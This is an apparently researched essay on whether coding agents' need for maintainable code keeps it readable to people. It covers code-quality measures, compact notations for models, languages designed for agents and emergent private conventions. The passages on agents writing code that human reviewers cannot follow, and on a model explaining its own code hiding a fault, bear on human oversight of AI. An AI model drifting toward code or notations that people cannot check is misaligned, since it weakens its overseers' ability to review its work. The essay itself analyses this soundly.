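# Whether coding agents' own need for maintainable code keeps it readable to people

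## What the question is, and how coding agents read code

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, write, run and change code over many steps, with little human input. Agents now write much of the world's new code, and later agents have to read and change it. The question is whether agents' need for maintainable code will keep it human-readable, meaning that a competent programmer can follow and check it with reasonable effort. Proponents of the dependence argument think it will. Others answer that agents could maintain code that people can't readily follow, or that agents write readable code today only because they learned from human examples.

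People ask this question because reading code is one way to check what an AI has built. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in a stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The filing does not define a contribution, so the figure is rough. According to the filing, engineers also increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line, and the daily volume of code per engineer has grown to more than 45 times its 2024 level. Engineers can't read 45 times faster than they did in 2024, so any remaining human review has to be selective or quick.

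People can also check agents' work without reading the code. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that the company screens every action before an agent carries it out. Screening catches a bad action when an agent attempts it, but reading the code can also reveal what an agent has left in it, including behaviour that no test exercises.

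### How an agent works on a repository

A repository is where a team keeps a program's files and the history of changes to them. An agent that works on a repository consists of a model, which takes in and produces text, and a harness, the program that carries out the model's requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model reads and writes text as tokens, each often a short word or a piece of one. It replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message and requests no more tools, which may be after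 hundreds of tool calls.

According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

Each new session of Claude Code starts without the conversation from earlier sessions. It does load the team's file of instructions for the project and the opening part of a memory file in which the agent has saved things it learned. Apart from these notes, an agent returning to a module it wrote yesterday is in much the same position as any other successor. In this report, a successor is any later reader that is an AI, whether a fresh session of the same model, another agent on the team or a newer model. A successor can learn the reasons for a design only if the code, the notes or the history of changes records them.

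The agent must next find the right place in the code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) explains that Claude Code does this largely by following references from file to file and by using grep, a command that lists every line containing a given piece of text. It keeps no index of the code, so names matter a good deal. A search for a common function name in a large codebase can return thousands of matches, and the agent then has to open files to see which are relevant. One remedy is to connect the agent to a language server, the software behind "go to definition" in a programmer's editor, which returns only references to one particular function.

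File and folder names also help. A file called `test_utils.py` in a folder of tests presumably has a different purpose from a file of the same name among the core logic, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this cue as useful to both people and agents. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, think it plausible that an agent finds a method called `normalize_query` more easily than one called `_xfm_q2`. The agent in the code editor Cursor can also search by meaning when it doesn't know the exact name, according to Cursor's *Large codebases*.

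Whatever the agent opens goes into its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. SD Times' *This week in AI dev tools* (2025) estimates that a window of the same size in an earlier model holds over 75,000 lines of code. Some companies use Claude Code on codebases with millions of lines, so the agent sees only a small part of them at once.

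Models recall the contents of the context window less accurately as it fills. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit early details. These limits matter most in long-horizon work, where a task or series of tasks is so long that the agent must reread its own code because that code is no longer in its context window.

Reading also costs money, since developers usually charge for models by the token. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices for Astra, the larger model, of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Each step adds to the prompt, so a file that the agent opens early is part of the input again at every later step. OpenAI charges only $0.40 per million tokens for input that it can reuse from an earlier query, which reduces the cost of including the file again but doesn't eliminate it.

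After editing the code, the agent runs the tests, which are short programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If the tests pass, the agent often stops there. This basic loop doesn't check whether a person could follow the new code. A team can add such a check, for example a script that enforces formatting rules after every edit, and can also ask for readable code in the project's instructions to the agent.

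### One function written three ways

Suppose that a library charges its members 10 cents a day for an overdue book and everybody else 25 cents. Idiomatic code is code written the way experienced human programmers usually write the language in question. In Python it might look like this:

```python
def late_fee(days_late, is_member):
    """Return the fine for an overdue book, in cents."""
    if days_late <= 0:
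        return 0
    if is_member:
        return 10 * days_late
    return 25 * days_late
```

A stripped version loses the description, the usual formatting and the meaningful names. The rest of the program now has to call it `f`:

```python
def f(a,b):
 if a<=0:return 0
 if b:return 10*a
 return 25*a
```

A bloated version keeps the names and adds checks that the function does not need:

```python
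def late_fee(days_late, is_member):
    """Return the fine for an overdue book, in cents."""
    fee = 0
    if days_late > 0:
        fee = 25 * days_late
        if is_member:
            fee = 10 * days_late
            if fee < 0:
                fee = 0
        if fee < 0:
            fee = 0
    if days_late <= 0:
        fee = 0
    if fee is None:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

The three give the same answer for any whole number of days. A member who is three days late owes 30 cents, and a test of this passes for all three. So they all work as far as the library's members are concerned.

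Code is agent-readable if a coding agent can find its way around it and change it correctly, whether or not a person could. If the library raises the members' rate to 15 cents, an agent that searches for "fee" or "member" will find the idiomatic and bloated functions immediately. The stripped function contains neither word, so the agent has to find it through the code that calls `f`. Once its four lines are in the context window, the agent may have little trouble changing them.

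A person could work out the stripped function too, since it is so short, but a hundred thousand lines in that style would be much harder. The bloated function is hard for people for a different reason. Each line is clear, but four of the six checks never affect the result, and a reviewer has to establish that before trusting the rest. The reviewer might reasonably stop at `fee < 0` and wonder which case the author had in mind.

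The word "maintainable" can hide this difference. Code is maintainable if somebody can change and extend it with little effort and risk, whether that is a programmer, an agent or both. Agents' own interests protect human readers only to the extent that what makes code maintainable by agents also makes it maintainable by people.

### Measures of code quality

Researchers seldom ask people to read all the code in a study. They use measures that a computer can calculate.

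The oldest measure in common use is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. McCabe (1976) proposed it in *A Complexity Measure* as a way to find modules that would be hard to test or maintain. He draws the code as a graph, in which each node is a block that runs straight through and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. For a single function with *e* edges and *n* nodes, the complexity is *e* − *n* + 2. The idiomatic `late_fee` has six nodes (two conditions, three return statements and a common exit) and seven edges, so its complexity is 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. Counting the conditions and adding one gives the same result, as long as two conditions joined by "and" count as two. McCabe had programmers break up or rewrite modules that scored above 10, a limit he called reasonable but not magical.

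Cognitive complexity is meant to measure how hard a program's flow of control is to understand. Campbell introduced it in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* for Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools. The score goes up by a point for each break in the top-to-bottom flow, such as an `if` or a loop, and by further points when one such structure sits inside another. Campbell compares two methods that both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. The one that uses a list of cases to turn a number into a word has a cognitive complexity of 1, while the one that uses nested loops to add up prime numbers has a cognitive complexity of 7.

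| Version of the function | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiomatic | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Stripped | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Bloated | 16 | 7 | 10 |

Both measures identify the bloated function, but they depend only on branching and nesting, so they can't distinguish the stripped one from the idiomatic one. That is a serious gap, because practitioners consider more than complexity when they make code more readable. In a June 2024 survey of 118 software practitioners, reported in *Code Readability in the Age of Large Language Models* (Takerngsaksiri, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2025), 86% said they consider descriptive names, 84% comments and documentation, and 82% complexity.

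Code smells are patterns that suggest a design problem but aren't themselves errors, such as duplicated code, deeply nested logic or a "God class" that does too many jobs. The company CodeScene uses the number and severity of the smells in a file to give it a CodeHealth score from 1 to 10. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) use this score to study how well models handle code of different quality, and count a file as healthy if it scores at least 9.

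A static-analysis program inspects code without running it and issues a warning wherever the code breaks one of its rules. The rules can cover likely bugs, complexity, dead code, naming and layout, so a suitable set would produce warnings for both the stripped `late_fee` and the bloated one. Trivedi and Schmitt measure how clean a codebase is by the number of warnings from Sonar's analyser, SonarQube, though they grant that clean code has no precise definition. Both work for Sonar, and Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, so each team has a commercial interest in the measure it uses.

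All these measures were originally designed to estimate how hard it is for people to test a module, follow its logic or change it safely, not to predict how well a language model would handle it. A study that finds agents do better on code with good scores therefore shows that the measures also predict, to some degree, how well agents work with code.

### How models learn to write code

Two stages of training affect the style of the code agents write. In pretraining, a model learns from large amounts of text and code to predict each token from the ones before it. People wrote much of that code, and a model that predicts it well has also learned its conventions, including the usual names, layout and comments. Public repositories are a likely source of the code, so Trivedi and Schmitt included private codebases in their experiment in case a model had memorised the public ones.

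Later, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and is then adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can do the scoring. The model writes code, the training system runs automatic tests on it, and code that passes earns a reward. Developers can add other terms to the score, such as a penalty for length or a rating of style. If the score depended only on tests, the idiomatic, stripped and bloated versions of `late_fee` would all earn the same reward.

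## The argument that agents need readable code themselves

All three versions of `late_fee` pass the same tests, but they may not be equally easy for the next agent to change. The dependence argument rests on this difference. Spelled out, it is a chain of five claims:

1. Agents have to reread code that they or other agents wrote earlier.
2. Unclear code makes the rereading more expensive or leads to mistakes.
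3. That cost reaches whatever shapes the way agents write, such as their training or their instructions.
4. What makes code clear to agents also makes it clear to people.
5. People can then follow and check the code with reasonable effort.

If the first three claims are true, agents will write code that agents can read. The other two claims are needed to conclude that people will be able to read it too.

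### Rereading and its cost

Agents already use most of their tokens on reading. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) tested a simple agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from software repositories. The agent used 76.1% of its tokens inspecting files and directories, 12.1% running programs and 11.8% editing. It would have to do some of that reading however clear the code was, so clearer code would save less than 76.1% of the tokens.

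*Maintainability in the age of coding agents* argues that agents cannot easily avoid rereading code by throwing it away and generating it again. Suppose a developer spends a week with an agent getting one part of a system to behave correctly, and six months later another agent rewrites that part from scratch. The rewrite discards the week's guidance and replaces code that has survived real use with code that nobody has checked yet. It may also change behaviour that users depend on but no specification mentions, such as the order of the elements in a data file. This argument is weaker for a small program whose tests cover everything that matters, where starting again may well take less work.

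Unclear code is expensive partly because the agent opens more files to understand it, and every later call to the model includes their contents again. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill but not the number of tokens the model processes (*FlowPlan*, 2026). *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) analysed agents' work on 500 problems and found that repeated input cost more in total than output did, even though each output token cost about 80 times as much.

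The second claim would fail if models became so good at reading code, and so cheap to run, that messy code hardly slowed them down. Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment shows some sign of this. Cleaner code made no difference to whether the agent finished its task, though it reduced the agent's "footprint" along the way.

### When clarity pays for itself

Let *c* be the extra effort that an agent spends on making a piece of code clear, *s* the average saving each time an agent reads it later, and *n* the number of later readings. The effort pays for itself if

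*n* × *s* > *c*

Suppose that tidying a module uses 50 cents' worth of tokens and spares each later agent from reading 10,000 tokens of other files. At an assumed price of $8 per million input tokens, this saves 8 cents per agent, so the tidying pays for itself with the seventh agent. The saving is larger if those tokens would have stayed in the prompt for another 50 steps. If reused input costs $0.40 per million tokens, those steps would have added 20 cents. The saving is then 28 cents per agent, and the tidying pays for itself with the second agent.

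Clear code may also prevent mistakes. If it lowers the chance of an error by one percentage point each time an agent reads it, and an error costs $100 to find and repair, it saves another $1 per reading on average. That is more than the saving on tokens, so the total saving can depend mostly on an error rate that nobody knows when the code is written.

Even agents that followed this rule perfectly would leave some code unclear. A payment module that agents consult every day has a high *n*, but a script that runs once has an *n* close to zero, so they would have little reason to tidy it. Agents would also stop tidying once it took more work than it would save them later, and a human reviewer might need the code to be much clearer than that.

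### When the writer does not bear the cost

The condition adds up costs that different parties may pay. If the writer pays only a fraction *b* of the later cost, it gains from writing clearly only when *b* × *n* × *s* > *c*. With ten later readings and a saving of 28 cents each, spending 50 cents on tidying saves $2.80 in total. A writer that pays a tenth of the later cost saves only 28 cents, less than the tidying costs, so it leaves the code as it is. If a developer trains a model only to pass the tests for the current task, *b* is zero, and the model gains nothing from writing clearly, however many later readings there are.

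The company that owns the code usually pays for both the writing and the rereading, so it has a reason to want clear code, but it may notice the cost late. In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, the consultant James Shore models a team for which each month of coding creates ten days of maintenance in the following year and five days in every year after that. If the team adopts an agent that doubles its output but also doubles the work of maintaining each piece of code, after about five months it is no more productive than before, and it then falls further behind. Shore calls the example extreme, and the maintenance figures are illustrative guesses, but a team that judged such an agent by its first few weeks would see the extra output and not the added maintenance.

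The difficulty of working with poorly written code later could influence how models write it in several ways. Developers could train models on sequences of tasks that each build on the code from the last. Customers could choose models whose code is cheaper to extend, or tell their agents to tidy up. Greptile, which sells AI code review, predicts that economic forces will push models towards "good, simpler, code because it will be cheaper overall", but it also thinks the industry is still concentrating on getting AI to work in the first place.

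Rereading doesn't seem to be enough without such a mechanism. *The coming loop* describes harnesses that repeatedly send agents back to the same code with little supervision. Each pass may add another small defence, often against an error that can't occur, and the system tends to become gradually harder to understand while appearing more robust. The bloated `late_fee` is a small example. Nothing in the loop penalises agents for making the code harder to read. A benchmark that checks only whether an agent completed its task doesn't either, which is why *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) calls for evaluations that cover later maintenance.

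### Whether the same code suits people

Borg and colleagues make the best-developed case for a shared standard, concluding that "human-friendly code is also more compatible with AI tooling". In their tests, models broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code when reorganising it, although the difference was not significant for the strongest model. In *CodeHealth as a Prerequisite and Compass for Coding Agents*, Borg adds that human readability "remains vital" because people will still read and review code when it matters most.

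Borg's position is weaker than the dependence argument. He thinks that healthy code suits both people and agents, but that doesn't mean agents will produce it unprompted, and his results suggest that they need help. When his team asked Claude Code to make Python files more maintainable, it removed every code smell from 5.7% of them. When they also gave it access to CodeHealth scores, the share rose to 52%. The agent could evidently write code that scored well for human readers, but a general request for maintainable code seldom got it to do so.

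The programmer Dave Thomas offers a reason why agents and people might need the same kind of code. In *Clean Code is Good For AIs, Too*, he describes asking Claude which style rules would suit it best if people's needs didn't matter. Claude designed a series of experiments in which it wrote the same code in two or more ways and gave each version to a separate agent with the same task. Claude and Thomas then both graded the results. After two days, Claude recommended long descriptive names, functions of about four lines, modules of up to about 700 lines, at most five local variables in one place, few dependencies between parts, and good comments. Thomas had expected something like minified JavaScript, which is code with the spacing and meaningful names stripped out.

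Most of this is standard advice for people. Thomas's explanation is that neither people nor models can keep a large program in mind at once, so both are "subject to the same limitations of attention and context". Short functions and clear names give both less to keep track of. He says he hasn't tested this theory and doesn't really know how to. The experiments don't settle whether he is right, since Claude chose what to compare and helped grade the results, and its training data presumably included the standard advice many times.

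Models and people could also have different limits. Mark Seemann's *Does code quality still matter* (2026) gives the example of duplicated code, which is bad for people because they can't search a whole codebase in their heads for every copy that needs the same change. An agent that could reliably find and update all the copies would have little reason to avoid duplication, but a person reading the code would still have to work out whether the copies matched.

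Agents and people may also differ in how much commenting helps them. Claude asked for comments, which surprised Thomas, who had advised against them for decades. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who worked with coding agents understood the resulting JavaScript better when it had fewer lines and a smaller proportion of comments. This is only a correlation, and some comments are much more useful than others. But an agent that writes many comments for later agents could be making the code harder for people to understand.

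Even if every function is clear, there may be too many for people to read. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports that he had a team of agents write a compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The agents produced 100,000 lines in two weeks. A reviewer checking 400 lines an hour would need 250 hours, or more than six full working weeks, to read it all. People would have to rely on a sound overall structure to decide which parts to read.

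People may also get worse at checking code, or do it less often. *(Im)Paired Programming* finds that coding agents make people more productive but harm their understanding of the code. Users mostly review the agent's edits instead of writing code, and they can accept them all with one click. Clear code makes a careful review easier, but users can still skip it.

### One agent, newer models and parallel agents

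The pressure to write clearly also depends on who will read the code next and what else that reader will know.

A single agent on long-horizon work can leave notes for its own later sessions. AI Engineer (2026), in an account of a conference talk, describes a harness that turns a broad request into a list of features, a progress file and a start-up script. Each later session begins by finding the working directory and reading the progress file. Such notes make clear code less necessary for the agent. If a note explains that `f` calculates library fines, the poor name hardly slows the next session. A later session of the same model may also share the habits of the one that wrote the code and guess correctly what it meant. So of the three cases, this one probably gives agents the least reason to write code that outsiders can follow, especially if people don't get to see the notes. The notes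 help only if they survive, so the team behind this harness stored its feature list in JSON, a structured data format that its models were less likely to overwrite than ordinary formatted text.

A newer model may not share an older model's private habits, so what suited the old one may not suit the new one. *Let's say farewell to human readable code*, an essay by a computer science teacher, argues that a program's AI author "can always be brought back" to explain or change its work, so nobody needs to put much effort into comments and readability. This works only while the old model remains available and its owner still wants to use it, and teams usually prefer to move to a better model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example from harness design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added resets to the harness.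 Anthropic warns that assumptions like this can become outdated as models improve.

An agent writing for an unknown future model therefore does best to follow conventions that any model is likely to know. At present those are mostly human conventions, so this case provides some of the best support for the dependence argument. But a newer model will probably also be better at working out unclear code, which reduces *s*.

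When agents work in parallel, others start reading new code almost at once. Carlini ran 16 agents on the compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. Each session began in a new, isolated environment with no context, and the agent spent significant time orienting itself. One agent's shortcut could therefore slow many others within days, but the agent that took it had its own task to finish, and the delay fell mainly on the rest of the team. The agents' shared need for clear code was not enough to produce it, so Carlini built the demand for clarity into the project. He told the agents to keep detailed project guides and progress files. Because models often rewrite functions that already exist, he also assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to criticise the design and improve its structure. He judged the resulting code reasonable, but nowhere near what an expert would write.

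In an online discussion of messy AI code, one commenter's best guess was that models write it because their training never requires them to maintain it. Citing long-horizon work and parallel agents, the commenter expected the code to become very clean once models have an incentive to work on their own code for longer. Someone who replied expected the improvement even sooner, because models can already review code well enough to provide feedback in training.

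The original prediction also has a second stage, which the commenter marked only with question marks. In that stage, models optimise for the design patterns that work best when many agents collaborate on the same code. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives some reason to take this seriously. Many multi-agent systems have depended on elaborate prompts, and Epoch AI expects developers to train agents to cooperate instead. Agents trained this way might settle on human conventions, since they already know them, or they might develop their own, which other agents could read easily but programmers would have to learn.

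## The argument that code can suit agents and not people

Opponents of the dependence argument mostly accept that agents will need code they can work with, but they doubt the fourth claim in the chain, that code clear to agents is also clear to people. Some also doubt the first claim, because agents may never reread much of what they write. A team at OpenAI already accepts code that departs from human taste as long as later agents can read it.

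### The analogy with chess and Go

The computer science teacher who argued that an AI author can always be brought back to explain its code also expects that code to become very hard for people to read. In the teacher's view, it looks familiar today because models learned from code that people wrote. Programs for chess and Go also began by imitating human play, then trained against themselves and found moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. Once models optimise code instead of imitating human code, the teacher expects them to drop human habits of clarity in favour of shortcuts that work well. People would then have to study programs by experiment, much as physicists study nature.

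*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a slightly different history in chess. Early engines combined human knowledge with enormous amounts of calculation. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero then learned to play at a superhuman level without human knowledge. This was possible because every chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, which provides a clear reward.

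Some programming has an equally clear reward. A person gives AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, some code and a scoring program. Language models propose changes, and the system compiles and scores each new version, then returns only the best correct programs to a pool for further changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies this method to calculations on encrypted data. AlphaEvolve also tracks the programs' length and complexity, but to keep the pool varied rather than to keep the code readable. The search could therefore keep the fastest version even if people couldn't understand it.

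The analogy is weaker for software that somebody will have to change later. A player who takes over a game of chess can continue from the position without knowing the reasons for the earlier moves. An agent that takes over a program has to work out what each part is for and what else depends on it. If training rewarded models for how well later changes went, it would favour code that is easy to change. But the code would only have to be easy for models to change, so the teacher could be wrong about tangled code and still be right that people won't be able to follow what models write.

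Even in chess, people may be able to understand moves that are hard to explain. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internals and kept those that were new compared with human games and that another AI could learn. They then turned these concepts into puzzles for four top grandmasters, who became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen to start regrouping on the other side.

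This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from unfamiliar code. But a research team had to select the concepts, and the people who learned them were among the best players in the world. Code that took this much help and skill to understand would not be readable enough for human review.

### Shorter notations for models

Code can become harder for people to read through changes in its formatting or notation, as well as through unfamiliar algorithms. Much of the punctuation and layout in ordinary code is there to help people read it, and it uses up tokens. Some experiments strip the formatting before a model reads the code, and others give the model a different notation.

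In *AI Coders Are Among Us*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) designed SimPy, an alternative grammar for Python intended for models. It removes or replaces line breaks, indentation, and many colons and brackets, and it turns keywords such as `def` into single new tokens. Every SimPy program has the same underlying structure as its Python original, so a converter can translate exactly in both directions. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the same code took 10.4% fewer tokens in SimPy than in Python.

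Models had to learn Python first to match Python's results consistently in SimPy. Of three small models trained only on SimPy, two solved fewer programming problems on the first attempt than models trained only on Python. When the researchers trained the models on Python and then on the same code in SimPy, all three did about as well as the models trained only on Python. This comparison slightly favors SimPy because the second stage gave those models extra training. One model trained for about 184,000 steps on Python, then 100,000 more on SimPy.

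Only about a quarter of the tokens in ordinary Python code are syntax, which limits what a new grammar can save. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sugar*, therefore shortened whole patterns of code. One of their patterns is a loop that adds an item to a list a given number of times. In the library's program, it might look like this:

```python
for day in range(days_late):
    fines.append(daily_rate)
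```

In the shorthand it becomes the following, where `§1001` stands for one new token that identifies the pattern:

```text
day §1001 days_late;fines;daily_rate
```

A program can look up pattern 1001 and restore the original loop. The researchers found 799 such patterns in solutions to programming puzzles, and replacing them with shorthand cut the solutions' tokens by 15.1%. Combining the shorthand with SimPy cut them by 22.4%. Three small models trained on the shorthand passed almost as many tests as models trained on ordinary code and wrote 7.7% to 11.2% fewer tokens.

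GPT-4.1, which hadn't been trained on Token Sugar, correctly finished 94.5% of a set of half-written Python functions, but only 51.2% when the first half was in the shorthand. Adding examples of the shorthand to the prompt raised the lower score to only 54.9%. A team that stored its code this way would therefore make work harder for any later model that hadn't learned the notation, including a better one from another company. This would be less of a problem for a developer that trained all its own models on the shorthand.

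SimPy is less of an obstacle to human readers than it looks, because an exact converter can show them the same code in ordinary Python. The converter can't improve the code, so the bloated `late_fee` would come back with all six of its checks. Models can also save tokens without a private notation. *ShortCoder* (2026) trained a model to write more concise code, which took 18.1% to 37.8% fewer tokens than the baseline's.

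### Programming languages for agents

Machine Design's *Will AI Replace Programmers?* quotes a more drastic prediction from Elon Musk, that by the end of 2026 "the AI will just create the binary directly", meaning the instructions that a processor runs. Musk told staff at his company xAI that this would eliminate traditional programming languages and even compilers, according to Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026).

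In his ploeh blog post *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026), Mark Seemann gives several reasons to keep programming languages even if nobody reads the code. Machine code for one kind of processor doesn't run on another. A model could write a separate version for each, but its output varies between attempts, so the versions might not behave alike. Many languages also have a type checker, which rejects whole categories of mistakes before the program runs. Seemann would like a language for AI to have as many such safeguards as possible, including some that human programmers would find inconvenient. These are good reasons to keep source code, but they don't show that it has to be easy for people to read.

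Several programmers have proposed or built languages with agents in mind. Ronacher (2026), in *A Language For Agents*, bases his suggestions on how many edits and attempts he saw agents need for common tasks. He finds that they work best when they can understand a piece of code from the few files they have open. Many existing languages let programmers save typing by leaving out information, such as whether a value is a number or text. Typing takes an agent little effort, so Ronacher would put more of this information back into the code.

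Vera, a language that Alasdair Allan created for models to write, departs further from human practice by having no variable names. `@Int.0` refers to the most recent whole number, and `@Int.1` to the one before it. Allan left names out because, he says, models often choose misleading ones or lose track of which name belongs to which value. But a person reading `@Int.0 / @Int.1` has to count back through the program to find out which number divides which, or run a command that comes with the language and prints the answer.

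Vera also requires every function to have a contract, which states what must be true before the function runs and what will be true afterwards. The division function's contract must state that the divisor isn't zero, and the compiler checks this at every call. Ronacher proposed the first five features in this table, and Vera has the last two.

| Feature | How it may help agents | What it does for people |
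|---|---|---|
| Module name in front of each imported function | A text search finds the right function | Shows where the function comes from |
| Types written out | The agent needn't run a language server | Makes review easier, though there is more to read |
| Declared effects, such as using the clock or a database | The agent knows what to replace in a test | Reveals what a function can touch |
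| Few macros or aliases | The code shows directly what it refers to | Removes a common source of confusion |
| Braces instead of meaningful indentation | Small edits are less likely to break the structure | Probably makes little difference |
| Numbered references instead of variable names | There are no names to confuse | Makes the code much harder to follow |
| A contract on every function | The compiler can check the agent's work | States what the function promises |

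People would want most of these features too. Ronacher himself notes that missing types frustrate human reviewers and that people have always struggled with macros. *Maintainable for whom?*, from the software company Mechanical Orchard, recommends explicit side effects, predictable structure, visible data flow and plenty of tests to help both people and agents maintain code. Aver, another new language, is explicitly designed for AI to write and people to review.

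These languages and the shorter notations are both meant to suit models, but in somewhat conflicting ways. SimPy and Token Sugar save tokens by removing text, while Ronacher and Allan add text so that agents make fewer mistakes. AkitaOnRails' *AI Agents* (2026) also leans towards extra text, guessing that the best languages for a machine are strict, verbose ones such as Rust, which many people find uncomfortable. If mistakes cost much more than tokens, as in the earlier example of a $100 repair, agents' needs will favour the explicit languages, which are generally better for people too.

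Agents may not need much training to use a new language. In Allan's own test, VeraBench, six models received a Vera manual that none had seen in training, and they solved 78% to 100% of the problems. Five of the six still did better in Python. Each model attempted the problems only once, so the exact scores mean little. Simon Willison (2026) got a similar result with nanolang, another language for coding models. The first program he got from a model didn't compile, but Claude Code fixed it after reading the project's examples. These results are much better than GPT-4.1's with Token Sugar, perhaps because models learn more from a manual or a folder of examples than from a few entries in a list of abbreviations.

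On his ploeh blog, Seemann imagines a language that only models read and suggests that its programs might still become tangled in ways that slow models down. Human advice about clean code might not help, since it deals with human limits. If the models couldn't solve the problem, people would have little chance of doing so.

### Private conventions among agents

Agents' code could also become unreadable to people without anybody designing a new language for it. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur and colleagues trained two simple agents to cooperate by exchanging symbols that had no meaning at the start. One agent saw an object, and the other had to find out attributes such as its colour and shape. The pair could earn nearly perfect scores while using the symbols in ways that people couldn't interpret. Their exchanges became more like human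 language only when the researchers restricted how they could communicate.

New learners can push such codes towards regularity. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), Li and Bowling periodically replaced the agents that received the messages, so the senders had to teach their code again. The codes became more structured, with similar objects tending to get similar messages. A newer model taking over a codebase is also a new learner and might exert similar pressure. But a regular code can still be unreadable to outsiders, because even if one symbol always means "red" and another always means "square", a person has to know what each symbol means to read it.

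None of these agents had a human language to start from, so they had to invent their own. Coding agents already share English, Python and many conventions for naming and arranging things. A private language would have to be enough of an improvement on these to justify the effort of establishing it, and every successor would have to learn it. The joint training that Epoch AI expects might make this worthwhile, especially if the agents always work with copies of themselves.

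Agents that can change their conventions might also choose ones that help people. *your software should build itself* describes a hypothetical agent that modifies its own programming language as a project grows. The agent could require each function to have a description, or each module to have a short summary followed by more detailed specifications. Either requirement would also help human reviewers.

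### Code that nobody maintains

Agents have little reason to tidy a script that runs once. Sun, Du and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to collect data from a website. The agent writes a script, runs it and hands over the data, and the user never looks at the script. But the user might want to read the script if it missed half the pages.

Some people would treat larger programs in much the same way. On this view, a team keeps the specification and the tests and generates the code from them, like the machine code that a compiler produces, which programmers rarely read. Mechanical Orchard finds two weaknesses in this comparison. A compiler gives the same result each time, whereas a model may not. Tests also cover only what somebody thought to test, and they can miss problems with security or performance. When the program fails in use, people still have to find out why.

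Teams have begun to replace code more freely. In another post from 2026, Willison describes a company that used agents to rewrite its separate iPhone and Android apps in React Native, a framework that works on both. If the choice proved wrong, the company could have agents port the apps back. Ronacher likewise had an agent build a JavaScript version of a network driver that already existed in other languages.

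But an agent porting a program, unlike one generating it from a specification, usually has to read the old version to find out what the new one should do, so an unreadable original makes the port harder. If a team keeps only the specification, people and agents have to maintain that instead. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) observes that natural language already dominates the specification and design of programs built with AI tools. It proposes documents that combine prose with executable code for both people and machines to read. A person could then readily see what the program is supposed to do, but would still have to read the generated code, or rely on some other kind of check, to confirm that it does nothing else.

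### Translation on demand

Perhaps stored code needn't be readable, as long as people can get a readable version when they need one. This is already happening in a mild form. Ronacher (2026), in *Fast and Hard Code*, reports that people now release programs in languages they don't know, such as Rust and Zig. The code may be clear to a Rust programmer, but its owner depends on an agent to explain it.

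How much the reader has to trust the translator depends on the kind of translator. SimPy's converter follows fixed rules and takes less than a millisecond for code of up to 500 tokens. Sun, Du and colleagues tested it by converting Python to SimPy and back. Only the spacing changed, and a standard set of sample programs gave the same results after the conversion. Anyone can repeat such a test, but a converter with fixed rules can restore only what the code still contains. Given the stripped `late_fee`, it could fix the layout, but the function's name would remain `f`.

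A language model could do more, such as guess that `f` calculates a library fine, suggest better names and explain the two rates in English. It could also guess wrong, or leave out the one unusual line the reader needed to know about. This matters most when people read code to find out whether an agent has left something harmful in it. If the model that wrote the code also explains it, a fault or an intention that affected the code may also affect the explanation. A different model would be a better check, although the reader would still have to trust it.

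Aver's documentation suggests relying on proof instead of an AI reviewer's opinion. A compiled Aver program can come with a certificate that a small, trusted proof checker verifies against that exact program. The reader then doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the code or the proof. But the certificate covers only the properties somebody stated, so people would have to be able to read those statements and notice if an important one was missing.

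When the translation is itself a program, a simpler safeguard is to run the translation. Sun, Du and colleagues say SimPy can be executed either directly or by translating it into Python and running that. If the computer runs the Python version that the reviewer has read, any translation mistake will be in the code the reviewer has read. An English summary doesn't offer this protection, because the computer still runs code that the reviewer hasn't read.

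## The argument that human-written training data keeps code readable

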